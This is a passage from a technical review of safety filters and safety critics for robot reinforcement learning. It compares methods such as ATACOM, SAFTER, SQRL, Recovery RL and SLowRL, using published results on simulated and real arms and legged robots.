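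A run counts as safe if the objects reach the target and are still there at the end, so the safe rate is more like a success rate than a count of accidents. This definition comes from *Safe PDE Boundary Control with Neural Operators* (Hu and Liu, 2024), which presents an earlier version of the filter.

The robot cannot measure the motion of all the water, so a network called a neural operator predicts the path of the objects from the sequence of commands so far. Li and colleagues trained it on recorded runs cut to random lengths so that it works at any point in a run. At every step, the filter combines the network's prediction with the objects' measured position and adjusts the command if the objects are not approaching the target fast enough. If the adjustment would exceed a set threshold, the filter passes on the original command, in case the network is wrong. This limits the harm from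 a bad network, but it also means the filter leaves unchanged the commands it rates as furthest from safe.

The table gives the percentage of safe runs.

| Task | No filter | Offline filter | Online filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a cube with a water jet | 57.8 | 18.2 | 80.2 |
| Gathering two objects | 45.5 | 27.3 | 63.6 |

The offline filter was worse than no filter. The gathering rates exactly match 5, 3 and 7 safe runs out of 11, so the sample may have been very small. Li and colleagues conclude that the filter "must be adapted online to the current base policy and environment dynamics".

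However, the online filter never changes its network's weights after training. At each step it receives the latest measured position and the commands it has already sent, whereas the earlier method worked offline on runs of a fixed length. The water followed the same physics in training and testing, so an outdated model does not explain the offline filter's failure. The result is good evidence that a filter should use fresh measurements at every step, but it does not show whether retraining helps, because neither filter was retrained.

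### What a margin from old data can cover

A margin such as *CAPSULE*'s measures how much the logged data scattered around the model's predictions. It can cover sensor noise, uneven ground and any other variation in the log. If the log includes trips with different loads but the model has no input for the load, the differences between loads add to the scatter and increase σ. The margin then covers most loads in that range, but it makes the robot more cautious with all of them.

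Even if the robot has not changed, the protection applies to each step separately. If each step at the edge of the limit has a 2.5 percent chance of an error larger than the margin, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 such steps is 92 percent.

A frozen model does not need to be very accurate. Tayal and colleagues also use a control-affine model learned from recorded data, for a simulated vehicle that has to avoid an obstacle. With the exact equations of motion, 99.5 percent of episodes were safe, compared with 98.3 percent with the learned model and 96.3 percent with a version that had a quarter of the training and three times the error. Random noise of up to 20 percent of the control range lowered the 98.3 percent figure to 97.9 percent. But the vehicle stayed the same in all these tests. Random noise, like the random pushes in the multi-robot experiment,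 is a milder problem than a changed motor.

Suppose the Hopper gets a stronger motor, so that one unit of action adds 0.2 to its speed instead of 0.1. The network that calculates σ takes only the state as input, so at a speed of 0.70 the margin is still 0.01. That margin covers the extra speed only for actions up to 0.1.

Adding the ensemble's disagreement to the margin would probably not help. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) measured disagreement among models that predict the results of a robot's actions. A change in lighting raised disagreement the most, but changed friction, a slippery floor and a sluggish arm left it unchanged or even lowered it. The models had all learned the old dynamics, so they made the same outdated predictions.

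Methods with formal guarantees assume that such changes won't happen. For example, *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) assumes that ice is equally slippery on every map. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), on adaptive cruise control, requires a limit on how much conditions can differ from those in the calibration data. It also requires the filter to stay frozen. Changing the filter requires a fresh calibration or another bound, so an engineer who retrains a model can't simply keep its old margin.

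Changed dynamics can be detected only after the robot has acted. *TRIAGE* (2026) compares predictions with outcomes on robot arms and weakens the policy's actions when the two differ. On their drone, Pan and colleagues recalculate the margin ten times a second from about the last second of errors. The margin can therefore grow after a change even if the network is frozen, but only after some errors have occurred. In their simulations, the margin needed about 10 seconds of data to cover the true disturbance as often as intended.

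A larger margin doesn't help if the model has the direction of an effect wrong. For example, suppose the ball with the reversed motor is at position 0.85 and the limit is 0.9. The learned sensitivity is 0.1 and the true one is −0.1, so the prediction for a full-strength action is wrong by 0.2. With a margin of 0.2 to cover that error, the layer would need an action of −1.5 or lower, but the lowest available is −1. A layer with a slack variable and a high penalty on slack therefore chooses −1, which the old model predicts will move the ball farthest from the wall, and the ball moves 0.1 closer to it.

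## Robots whose constraints are written down instead of learned

One way to avoid outdated training data is to build the safety layer without learning. For many robots, an engineer already knows how each motor moves the arm and can write the limits, such as the range of a joint or the height of a table, as formulas. A layer built from these formulas needs no pre-training. The main example is ATACOM, short for "Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold", which Liu, Tateo and colleagues (2022) presented in *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*.

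### Moving along a surface

ATACOM gives the policy a different set of actions, all of which are safe, whereas action projection corrects the policy's unsafe actions. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an explanation by the method's developers, compares this to a point that stays on a sphere because its velocity is always tangent to the surface. In ATACOM, the surface consists of the states that satisfy the constraints, and the policy can only choose directions along it.

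Most limits define a region rather than a surface, so ATACOM adds a coordinate μ, called a slack variable, that measures the room left before the limit. This differs from the slack in *CAPSULE*, which was a permitted violation.

Suppose a robot at position x must not pass a wall at x = 1, and the policy controls its velocity u. Then μ = 1 − x, and in a plane with axes x and μ the safe states form the line x + μ = 1, ending at the wall where μ = 0. ATACOM lets μ change at the rate α(μ) · u_μ, where u_μ is an artificial second command and α is a function that is zero at μ = 0 and grows with μ. The robot stays on the line if

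u + α(μ) · u_μ = 0.

All pairs (u, u_μ) that satisfy this equation lie along a single direction, and the policy's action a determines how far to go in that direction. With the direction scaled to length 1, the robot's velocity is

u = a · α(μ) / √(1 + α(μ)²).

With α(μ) = 10μ and a policy that keeps pushing towards the wall with a = 1, the velocity is 0.995 at a distance of 1, 0.71 at 0.1 and 0.10 at 0.01. The robot slows down smoothly and never reaches the wall, even with an untrained policy. If it can also move sideways, its movement parallel to the wall doesn't change. Different commands still produce different speeds, so the method avoids the action aliasing that projection causes.

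The formula slows the robot as much when it moves away from the wall as when it moves toward it. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that ATACOM hinders exploration, especially early in training, and presents a modified version that learns significantly faster.

The full controller adds two terms. One compensates for motion that the policy did not cause, such as an obstacle coming closer. The other pulls the robot back if it has left the surface, which happens because digital controllers update in steps. For example, a point on a circle of radius 1 that takes a straight tangent step of 0.1 ends up 1.005 from the centre. Halving the step cuts this error to about a quarter. According to Robohub, violations can't be exactly zero, but running the controller faster makes them as small as necessary.

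### What the engineer has to get right

The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) requires the constraints to be smooth functions of the state. The model of the robot's dynamics must have the same control-affine form as in *CAPSULE*, but here the engineer supplies the model. The robot can't be at more limits at once than it has independent controls, and some action within the motors' range must satisfy the constraints.

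The model does not have to be perfect. If the robot's actual velocity differs from the model's by at most ω, and the correction term has strength λ, then in theory the robot violates a distance constraint by at most ω/λ. With an error of 0.1 metres per second and λ = 10 per second, the maximum violation is 1 centimetre. The result does not cover a reversed motor, because the correction term would then push the robot further past the limit, and the error would grow.

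Liu and colleagues tested inaccurate models in a simulation of air hockey, in which a KUKA robot arm shoots a puck at a goal. They set the arm's maximum speed in the model to between 50 and 150 percent of its true value. With the correct value, 0.1 percent of episodes included a violation, mainly because the controller ran only 50 times a second and the arm did not follow its commands exactly. Models that underestimated the speed generally led to fewer violations than models that overestimated it, but the arm hit the puck more slowly and scored less often. When the model overestimates the speed, the layer sends commands that the arm cannot carry out. Worn motors would probably cause the same problem, because the model would still contain the old speed.

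### A day of learning on a real robot

The researchers then let a policy learn on the real arm. The safety layer had 21 constraints, which Liu lists in the talk *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*. Fourteen kept the joints within their range, five kept the mallet on the table surface and inside its edges, and two kept the elbow and wrist off the table.

The policy first trained in simulation, where it scored in 86 percent of attempts (the paper gives 87). On the real robot, it scored in 12 percent. The real arm and puck moved slightly differently than they did in simulation, and scoring a goal requires a precise hit.

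Before training the policy further, the researchers recorded 100 episodes on the real robot, which took about 48 minutes according to another talk, *ATACOM*. They used these episodes to retrain the value function, the network that estimates future reward, because the version from the simulation would have made the policy worse. The policy then trained for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back after each attempt. It was worse after 500 episodes than at the start, but by the end it scored in 71 percent of attempts. A conventional planning program scored in 30 percent, although it hit the puck harder. The policy also learned to allow for uneven airflow, which made the puck drift more on the right side of the table, while the planner did not.

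The record of violations is less complete. Liu and colleagues ran 100 test episodes after every 500 training episodes and report that the largest violation in these tests was "close to zero". They give no figure for the 3,000 training episodes, in which the policy also tried random variations. If the 0.1 percent rate from the simulation applied, about three of those episodes would have included a violation, but the real arm may have differed more from its model than the simulated robot did.

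The simulation was inaccurate enough to ruin the policy's aim, but the arm stayed within its limits, probably because none of the 21 constraints involves the puck. The constraints depend on the arm's joint angles, which sensors measure, and on the dimensions of the arm and table, which had not changed. The policy and value function needed retraining because they depended on how the puck moved.

### The same layer under a robot foundation model

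Robot foundation models are large networks that learn from demonstrations on many robots and carry out written instructions. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting ATACOM between such a model and the motors. The researchers approximated the arm's shape with spheres. They drew a box around each obstacle themselves, using three depth cameras and a pre-trained network that helped to outline the objects. The foundation model chose actions 15 times a second, and ATACOM adjusted them 60 times a second.

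In tests on three tasks, the foundation model π0 controlled a Franka arm that put objects into a box. Without the safety layer, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles, although the 300 demonstrations for these tasks were safe. With the layer, every run was safe, the average time rose from 23 to 25 seconds, and success rates were similar overall. The success rate rose on the easiest task because the gripper stopped hitting the table and lined up better with the fruit.

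The researchers also fine-tuned another model, OCTO, for simulated air hockey and tested it at several stages of training. With the layer, it stayed within the limits at every stage. This supports the idea that a layer can remain the same while the policy changes.

The policy may still need training to work well with a constraint layer. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) tests a different layer on a later model, π0.5. Enforcing the constraints only at run time kept the robot safe, but when the constraints moved, the robot performed much worse than one whose policy had also learned how the layer changes its actions.

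### Checking that the robot can still stop

ATACOM accounts only for the current step, so a robot can avoid each obstacle and still end up trapped. Liu and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot among ten circling obstacles. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the robot reached its target without a collision.

| Obstacles' top speed, relative to the robot's | Exact velocities | Velocities estimated from noisy positions | Obstacles treated as stationary |
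|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 93 | 55 |
| 100% | 90 | 64 | 34 |
| 150% | 87 | 58 | 24 |

Measuring the obstacles' velocities helped a great deal, but even exact values did not prevent every collision. Sometimes several obstacles closed in at once and left the robot no safe action, and the fastest ones could move faster than the robot.

SAFTER is a written filter that looks further ahead, though only among stationary obstacles. Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, use it on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. A policy chooses the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds ten times a second, and a separate frozen network moves the legs. Each time, the filter

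- measures the distance to obstacles in 120 directions with a laser scanner that has a range of 5 metres;
- predicts the robot's path if it started to stop now;
- checks 20 points in time over the next 4 seconds to see whether any measured obstacle would be inside an ellipse around the robot, which gives 2,400 conditions;
- checks that the robot would end up with at least 0.6 metres of extra room.

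This stopping movement is the backup manoeuvre. To avoid solving a projection problem with thousands of constraints, the filter combines their margins c into a single number, the soft minimum:

−(1/κ) · log Σ e^(−κc).

The combined margin is always slightly below the smallest individual margin. With κ = 50, for example, margins of 0.10 and 0.12 combine to 0.094. Because only one constraint remains, the filter can use the same kind of closed-form correction as the 2018 layer. A decision takes about 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 31 milliseconds when a solver handles the constraints separately.

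The policy trained with the filter on five simulated maps of round obstacles. Cinun and Hu then tested it on three new maps, with 500 episodes each. The low-shift map kept the rows of obstacles but added more and swapped the start and goal. The medium-shift map narrowed the passages between rows. The high-shift map had obstacles of different sizes, one of them square, and even tighter gaps. The table gives success rates in percent.

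| Version | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without a filter | 34.2 | 20.8 | 17.4 |
| Filter without a backup manoeuvre | 69.0 | 48.4 | 33.8 |
| SAFTER | 98.8 | 88.6 | 61.4 |
| SAFTER, no penalty for corrections in training | 95.6 | 94.4 | 76.2 |
| SAFTER, training ignores how the filter changes actions | 89.8 | 41.6 | 6.2 |

No SAFTER episode timed out, so the remaining 1.2, 11.4 and 38.6 percent ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall. In real trials, SAFTER succeeded in 22 of 30 on one course, compared with 17 for the filter without a backup manoeuvre, and in 23 of 30 on the other, compared with 5.

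The policies in the last three rows run with the same filter and differ only in how they were trained. Their failure rates on the high-shift map range from 20.6 to 93.8 percent, so the filter alone did not keep the robot safe. The filter's guarantee applies to a simplified robot under continuous control, and it does not cover hidden obstacles, the body's failure to follow commands exactly, or what happens between checks.

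Tight gaps may be another reason. With the published settings, the last check fails in any gap narrower than about 2 metres, even if the robot stands still in the middle. The guarantee no longer applies there, although the filter still corrects actions.

### Which changes make the formula wrong

A written layer can handle a change without an update if the changed quantity is one of its measured inputs or does not appear in its formula. An obstacle in a new place changes the laser readings, and SAFTER uses the new distances straight away. A new policy or a puck that slides differently does not affect ATACOM's constraints.

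If something the formula treats as fixed changes, the same problem arises as with the car's worn brakes. SAFTER's model assumes that the robot's speed falls by a factor of e every eighth of a second, so from its top speed of 2 metres per second it should stop within 0.25 metres. On a wet floor it may slide further. The extra 0.6 metres may cover this, but the laser scanner does not measure grip, so the filter will keep predicting the same stopping distance. Cinun and Hu did not test this, as they changed only the layout in their simulations. Similarly, if an arm picks up a long tool, the spheres that represent its shape no longer cover everything that can hit an obstacle.

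Fixing these errors does not require retraining, because the layer has no learned weights. An engineer can measure the new stopping distance or add spheres for the tool, and can see from the formula which number to change. This is a strong reason to use written constraints where they are practical. However, someone has to notice the change first, and Liu says that engineers must carefully verify the constraints for each task.

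Some constraints are also too complicated to write by hand. For robots working near people, Liu uses a network trained to calculate the distance to a moving human body. The rest of the layer is still a formula, but the network needs training data that cover the different ways people move, so that part again requires a pre-learning phase.

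## Safety critics carried over to a new task

Researchers train a safety critic to estimate the risk of a later failure, such as a fall. A fall is easy to recognise, but it is hard to say which earlier actions made it inevitable, and nobody can write a formula for the moment when a stumbling robot can no longer avoid it. Written constraints such as ATACOM's do not help identify that moment, and neither does a model that predicts only the next step. The critic's training data has to include failures, so researchers would like to train it once and then use it for new tasks.

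### Predicting a failure several steps ahead

Ju, Peters and Arenz, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, give the example of a walking robot that scuffs a foot without immediate harm but may be unable to recover a few steps later. They trained critics with horizons of 1, 10, 25 or 50 time steps and tested them on a simulated four-legged Unitree Go2. Under strong disturbances, the robot tended to fall more often with the one-step critic. The 50-step critic was harder to train and often too cautious. The best compromise was 25 steps, or half a second.

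Two methods from 2020, SQRL and Recovery RL, have no fixed horizon. They link the risk of each action to the risk of the next one. Let c(s) be 1 if s is a failure state, such as lying on the ground, and 0 otherwise. The critic Q then has to satisfy

Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ].

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, and E is the average over the possible outcomes. A failure ends the episode, so the second term is zero when c(s) = 1. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives distant failures less weight. With γ = 1, Q is the probability that the robot will ever fail if it takes action a now and follows the policy afterward.

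Training adjusts the critic's network on recorded steps to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. The network first learns that the last action before a fall is dangerous, then the action before that, and so on.

If the robot is certain to fall n steps from now, Q equals γⁿ. The default settings in *Learning to be Safe*, the paper that introduced SQRL, are γ = 0.7 and a risk threshold of 0.1. If the fall is certain and six steps away, the action has a value of 0.12 and the safety layer rejects it. At seven steps, the value is 0.08 and the layer allows the action. A larger γ extends this range, but if γ is too large, high values spread so far from the obstacles that safe and unsafe places become hard to tell apart. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) shows this with maps of the estimated risk.

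### Why the data must include failures

If a robot's records contain no failures, c(s) is always 0. A critic that outputs zero for every action then satisfies the equation, even though it would approve every action, including unsafe ones.

The critic could learn from failures the robot collects while learning the task, but it would then be least reliable when the robot needs it most. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) reports that with a deliberately cautious critic, failures still occurred when the permitted risk was zero, mainly because the critic's estimates were inaccurate early in training.

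Pre-training moves the failures a safety critic learns from to a simulation or a supervised session, where they do less harm. A small number of failures can be enough. For a simulated task in which a gripper lifts one block without toppling others, Thananjeyan and colleagues normally used 20,000 recorded steps, of which 363 contained a failure. The method still worked well with 1,000 steps, which would include about 18 failures at the same rate. Performance dropped significantly with fewer steps.

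### SQRL: learning on an easier task first

SQRL stands for "safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning". It gathers data on failures in a pre-training task where they are acceptable, for example because the robot is simulated or moves slowly. The policy and the critic learn this task together. The policy explores widely, and the software favours actions whose estimated risk is just below the threshold, because the critic learns most about the safety boundary from them.

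On the new task, the policy keeps learning and the critic stays fixed. At each step the software draws several candidate actions from the policy, discards those above the risk threshold and picks one of the rest. If all the candidates are above the threshold, it picks the one with the lowest risk. The algorithm also penalises the policy for proposing risky actions.

The researchers tested SQRL on three simulated tasks:

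- A point had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or taking a longer way round. It fell into a pit about 1 percent of the time while learning.
- A four-legged robot, the Minitaur, practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5 percent of the time. A policy with the same pre-training but no critic fell about three times as often.
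- A five-fingered hand practised quarter turns of a cube and then had to turn it further. It dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but the policy without a critic became better at the task.

These figures leave out the pre-training, which lasted 500,000 steps for the Minitaur and a million for the hand. There was no test on a physical robot.

On the bridge task, an engineer could change the robot's caution by changing one number, the threshold. The robot went around the lava at a threshold of 0.05 and took the bridge at 0.2. SQRL also coped with a 25 percent increase in the friction under the Minitaur's feet, according to the paper. That is only one change in dynamics, and the paper's safety proof doesn't cover it. The proof assumes that the critic's estimates are exact and that the pre-training data include every state and action the robot will meet. A critic trained before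 the friction changed still estimates the risk of falling as if it hadn't.

### Recovery RL: a critic that keeps learning

Recovery RL uses two policies. The task policy is trained only to earn reward, and a recovery policy takes over when the critic rates the task policy's proposed action as too risky. The algorithm then records the outcome as if the proposed action had been taken, so that the task policy learns what its proposals lead to. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely succeeded. Other researchers later used the two-policy design on walking robots.

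Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately produced the dangerous data. In the navigation tasks and on the physical robot, they started the robot at random places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the block-lifting tasks, they added random noise to the gripper's movements near the blocks. They trained the critic and the recovery policy on this data, then kept updating both after every step of the new task.

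The table shows how many failures the pre-training data contained. The last column covers the version in which a network picks the recovery action directly, and gives the share of later failures that happened while the recovery policy was already in control.

| Task | Recorded steps | Steps with a failure | Later failures during recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83 |
| Maze, from camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72 |
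| Lifting a block | 20,000 | 363 | 95 |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 55 |
| Surgical robot among obstacles | 6,000 | 649 | 0 |

In the first three tasks, the critic usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the failure or took over too late. On the surgical robot, the critic never detected the danger.

The robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, whose cable-driven arms are delicate and move imprecisely. It had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Thananjeyan and colleagues ran each method three times. Recovery RL generally collided less and succeeded more often than both a policy without constraints and one that traded reward against estimated risk.

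The Recovery RL paper plots failure counts without giving exact figures. Its main measure is the ratio of successes to failures, with 1 added to each count. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in simulation and 3 times as high on the surgical robot. A method can also raise this ratio by succeeding more often, so failures did not necessarily fall by the same factor.

### Frozen and updated critics compared

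On the simulated block-lifting task in Recovery RL, freezing the critic and the recovery policy after pre-training gave somewhat worse results than continuing to update them. Skipping the pre-training worsened results far more. The effect of freezing suggests that a critic can benefit from updates even when only the policy is changing. The comparison provides little evidence about a robot that has changed, because the blocks and the gripper behaved the same throughout.

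The evidence from SQRL is less clear. *Learning to be Safe* describes a test on the Minitaur with and without "online training of the safety critic". With online training, the robot fell less often in pre-training and later earned more reward on the faster walk. But the caption refers to online training during pre-training, and the published procedure for the new task has no step that updates the critic. The test therefore seems to compare two ways of preparing a critic, and it doesn't compare failure counts on the new task between a frozen critic and an updated one.

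### A critic describes one policy's risk

Unlike a one-step model, a safety critic depends on which policy chose the actions in its training data, because its equation includes a′, the policy's next action.

Suppose a robot is about to step onto a narrow bridge. A clumsy policy falls off 40 percent of the time and a careful one 2 percent of the time, so with γ = 1 the step has a risk of 0.4 under the clumsy policy and 0.02 under the careful one. If the risk threshold is 0.1, a critic trained on the clumsy policy would stop the careful policy from crossing, while a critic trained on the careful policy would let the clumsy one cross.

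SQRL's developers ran into the first of these errors. If the data include episodes from the random policy used at the start of training, the critic rates even cautious actions as dangerous, because reckless actions follow them in those episodes. The developers therefore trained the critic mainly on recent episodes in which it had already filtered the actions.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes training a critic that works from camera images on the actions of a policy optimized only for safety. This also leaves a gap in the critic's training data. Such a policy may never grasp a bag, so the critic has little data on dragging one across a table, which the task policy will attempt.

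One remedy, used in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024), is to refit the critic to the pre-trained policy using the old data, before that policy starts learning on the new task. This requires no new failures, but it cannot teach the critic about situations missing from the old data.

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) introduces FARL, a successor to Recovery RL that uses a world model, a network that predicts how the situation will develop. Before each action, FARL uses this model to simulate the next few steps under the current task policy and adds up the predicted risk. The risk estimate therefore changes as the policy changes, even though the world model and the recovery policy are not retrained.

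In four simulated tasks, the researchers replaced the world model with a critic like Recovery RL's. In a task where the arm hits a ball into a goal, an average of 1,687 episodes included a failure over a million steps of learning with the critic, compared with 879 with the world model. In the other three tasks, the critic led to 14 to 32 percent more episodes with a failure, though the smallest of these differences is well within the variation between runs.

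FARL also worked on a real Franka arm. People spent 10 to 20 minutes per task steering the arm into typical failures by remote control. Over 50 training episodes per task, the arm then had 73.1 percent fewer failures on average than with the same learning algorithm and no protection. Li and colleagues kept the recovery policy fixed because they had few examples of failure. They say this made exploration safer, but they publish no comparison with a recovery policy that was updated during training.

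In their master's thesis, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (2026), Chen and Nan did the reverse, freezing the task policy and continuing to update the pre-trained critic and a recovery policy. In simulation, the share of episodes with a collision fell from 70 percent to zero for an arm reaching past an obstacle, and from 65 to 41 percent in a large maze. The baseline had no safety layer, so the comparison does not show how much the updates contributed.

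### New dynamics require new failures

None of these remedies gives the critic information about changes to the robot itself. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addressed that case in simulation. It pre-trained a critic on records from several versions of a robot, each with a different joint disabled. It used meta-learning, which searches for network weights that can be adapted to a new version in a few further training steps. The critic then learned from a small set of records from the newly damaged robot and kept learning during the task.

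Carrying a safety critic over to a new task cut violations by up to half compared with earlier methods. The advantage was largest for the HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, where losing a joint changes which movements are safe.

The researchers collected the "small" set of records for the HalfCheetah by moving the damaged robot at random for 40,000 steps, which caused 2,400 violations. The published violation counts exclude these. A quarter of the data, with about 600 violations if they were evenly spread, worked nearly as well, but with an eighth the critic became noticeably less accurate. In a simpler navigation task, about 100 steps with 15 violations were enough. On a physical robot, each violation during collection could cause more damage.

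### Two critics on unfamiliar ground

Ju and colleagues train safety critics alongside the policy in simulation to estimate the probability that the robot will stay upright for the next 25 steps. As the policy improves, falls become rare, and the critics could become less accurate at predicting them, so the researchers store unsafe examples separately and draw 80 percent of each training batch from that store.

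The safety critic has two versions. The state-only critic rates states, so the safety layer must predict which state an action will lead to. It does this with the simulator's nominal model, which describes the robot under standard conditions. The state-action critic rates the action directly and learns from the observed results of each action, including in episodes with altered masses, friction and delays.

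Both versions learned on flat ground, and the researchers then tested them on uneven ground with pushes twice as strong. In one recorded run, the state-only version predicted that safety would drop to about 0.5, but when the robot reached the next state, the same critic rated it close to 1. The critic rated states correctly, but the nominal model had predicted the wrong state, so the safety layer made corrections that the robot did not need. If the model instead predicted a state that was safer than the real one, the safety layer would miss a coming fall.

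The state-action critic kept the robot upright more often than the state-only critic under pushes and on uneven ground. It did worse when the researchers frequently added large random errors to the policy's actions, probably because it takes those actions as a direct input.

Ju and colleagues also compared the state-action version with SafeFall, a fall predictor for humanoid robots, under pushes.

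| Measure | State-action, flat | SafeFall, flat | State-action, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average warning before a fall (steps) | 30.0 | 12.1 | 24.8 | 16.8 |
| Unsafe episodes rated safe (%) | 8.0 | 16.8 | 17.6 | 24.8 |
| Safe episodes rated unsafe (%) | 7.4 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 1.3 |

At 50 steps per second, the state-action critic gave 0.6 seconds of warning on flat ground and 0.5 seconds on uneven ground. It raised more false alarms than SafeFall but missed fewer falls. The paper gives an overall accuracy of about 60 percent for both predictors, which is hard to reconcile with the low error rates it reports, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

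Even the better critic rated unsafe episodes as safe more than twice as often on ground it had not trained on. Ju and colleagues have not yet tested the critic on a physical robot and propose fine-tuning it with data from one.

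## Legged robots that keep learning under a fixed safety mechanism

A safety critic trained in simulation can misjudge real ground, so some researchers protect walking robots with simpler, hand-set limits on tilt, height and speed. When the robot crosses a limit, it is treated as close to falling and a recovery policy takes over. The limits and the recovery policy stay fixed while the task policy learns on the real robot.

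### Taking over and handing back

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, used this design on four-legged robots. They call the states close to a fall the safety trigger set. For the Laikago, a 24-kilogram robot that they simulated, the recovery policy takes over if the body

- drops below 0.4 metres or rises above 0.55 metres;
- tilts more than 15 degrees sideways, forwards or backwards;
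- moves sideways faster than 0.5 metres per second;
- rolls faster than about 29 degrees per second.

The recovery policy returns control to the task policy only if an approximate model of the body's position, tilt and speed predicts that the robot would stay out of the trigger set for the next few steps under the task policy. Without this check, the task policy might push the robot straight back into the set as soon as it left. The recovery policy takes over based only on the robot's current state, without using the model.

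In simulation, the researchers tested this look-ahead on a "catwalk" task, in which the robot walks with its left and right feet close together. The robot fell an average of 551 times during training without the look-ahead, 335 times with a look-ahead of 10 steps (0.16 seconds) and 204 times with 20 steps. With 20 steps, the recovery policy was in control almost twice as often as with none. Under Recovery RL, which relies on a learned critic instead of fixed limits, the robot fell 603 times.

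### Four falls on a real robot

The researchers then trained a 12.7-kilogram Unitree A1 on three tasks.

| Task | Training data (minutes) | Falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking efficiently | 45 | 0 | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| Catwalk | 29 | 0 | Feet 0.09 metres apart, 41% closer than normal |
| Balancing on two diagonal legs | 28 | 4 | Up to four jumps while balancing |

The paper reports fewer than five falls in 115 minutes of hardware time, although the times for the three tasks add up to 102 minutes. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) gives the exact count as four. For a rough comparison, real four-legged robots in *Gait in Eight* (2025) learned to walk without a recovery policy and fell 15 to 43 times in runs of 17 to 40 minutes.

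In the balancing task, the recovery controller's share of the time steps fell from 82.5 percent to 67.5 percent, so even at the end the task policy was in control for only about a third of the time. In the efficient walking task, the recovery controller's share fell from 20 percent to almost zero.

The safety mechanism on the real robot was also simpler than the one in simulation. The look-ahead needed too much computation, so the researchers switched it off and let each recovery last one second. They replaced the learned recovery policy with a conventional controller tuned in simulation, because it worked better on the A1. Before learning began, they also adjusted the trigger set on the A1 itself, using a policy that acted at random, until the limits prevented falls. The mechanism then stayed fixed during learning.

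### SLowRL: small additions to a frozen policy

In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) start with a policy that can already trot or jump in simulation. Such policies usually perform worse on a real robot, so the researchers fine-tune theirs on a Unitree Go2.

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W₀. Full fine-tuning can change every number in that matrix. SLowRL instead uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method developed for large language models. It freezes W₀ and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so the layer calculates

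W₀x + BAx

(leaving out a constant scaling factor). In the smallest version, called rank 1, A is a single row and B a single column. A reduces the input to one number, and B multiplies that number by a separate weight for each output. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W₀ has 65,536 weights, while A and B together have 512. B starts at zero, so the robot at first behaves exactly as it did under the original policy.

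Rank 1 was enough; learning was slower with ranks 2, 4 and 8, and they did not overtake it even after 230 minutes. The value function also had to adapt, as it did for the air hockey robot. When the researchers froze the value function, the policy failed to learn a good gait.

The safety mechanism has a trigger with hand-set limits, such as on the body's tilt, and a recovery policy that returns the robot to a stable standing position. The recovery policy was trained in simulation from many starting states, with random pushes and random changes to mass and friction. Its goal does not depend on the task, so the same policy works for both trotting and jumping.

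The researchers set the limits by hand because those learned in simulation often did not match the real robot. They hope to learn the limits on hardware in future, which would mean training part of the safety mechanism after deployment.

### Falls and training time

The table gives the average number of failures during fine-tuning, over four runs. Failures include falls, collisions and joints moving past their limits.

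| Method | Trot | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no safety mechanism | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| Full fine-tuning with the safety mechanism | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| SLowRL | 0.0 | 2.0 |

These failure counts are uncertain. The paper's text gives 27 failures instead of 17.5 for jumping with full fine-tuning and the safety mechanism, and it describes SLowRL as having none. It also does not state whether the failures happened in simulation or on the real robot.

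If the table is right, the same trigger and recovery policy left very different numbers of failures depending on how the task policy learned. This is probably because full fine-tuning produces more abrupt commands, which can put the robot in a position it cannot recover from. When the robot was learning to trot, SLowRL reduced the change in commands from one step to the next by 89 percent, compared with 39 percent for full fine-tuning. Daneshmand and colleagues did not test low-rank fine-tuning without the safety mechanism, so it is unclear how many falls the mechanism prevented in SLowRL.

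The paper's headline 46.5 percent reduction in fine-tuning time is the average of two tests in which a policy trained in one simulator had to adapt to another. SLowRL regained the original performance 38 percent sooner for trotting and 55 percent sooner for jumping.

The results on the real Go2 cover only jumping. In 60 minutes, SLowRL raised the average reward from −19 to −7, while full fine-tuning with the same safety mechanism levelled off near −15. The paper gives no separate count of falls for these runs.

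### Retraining the policy to suit the filter

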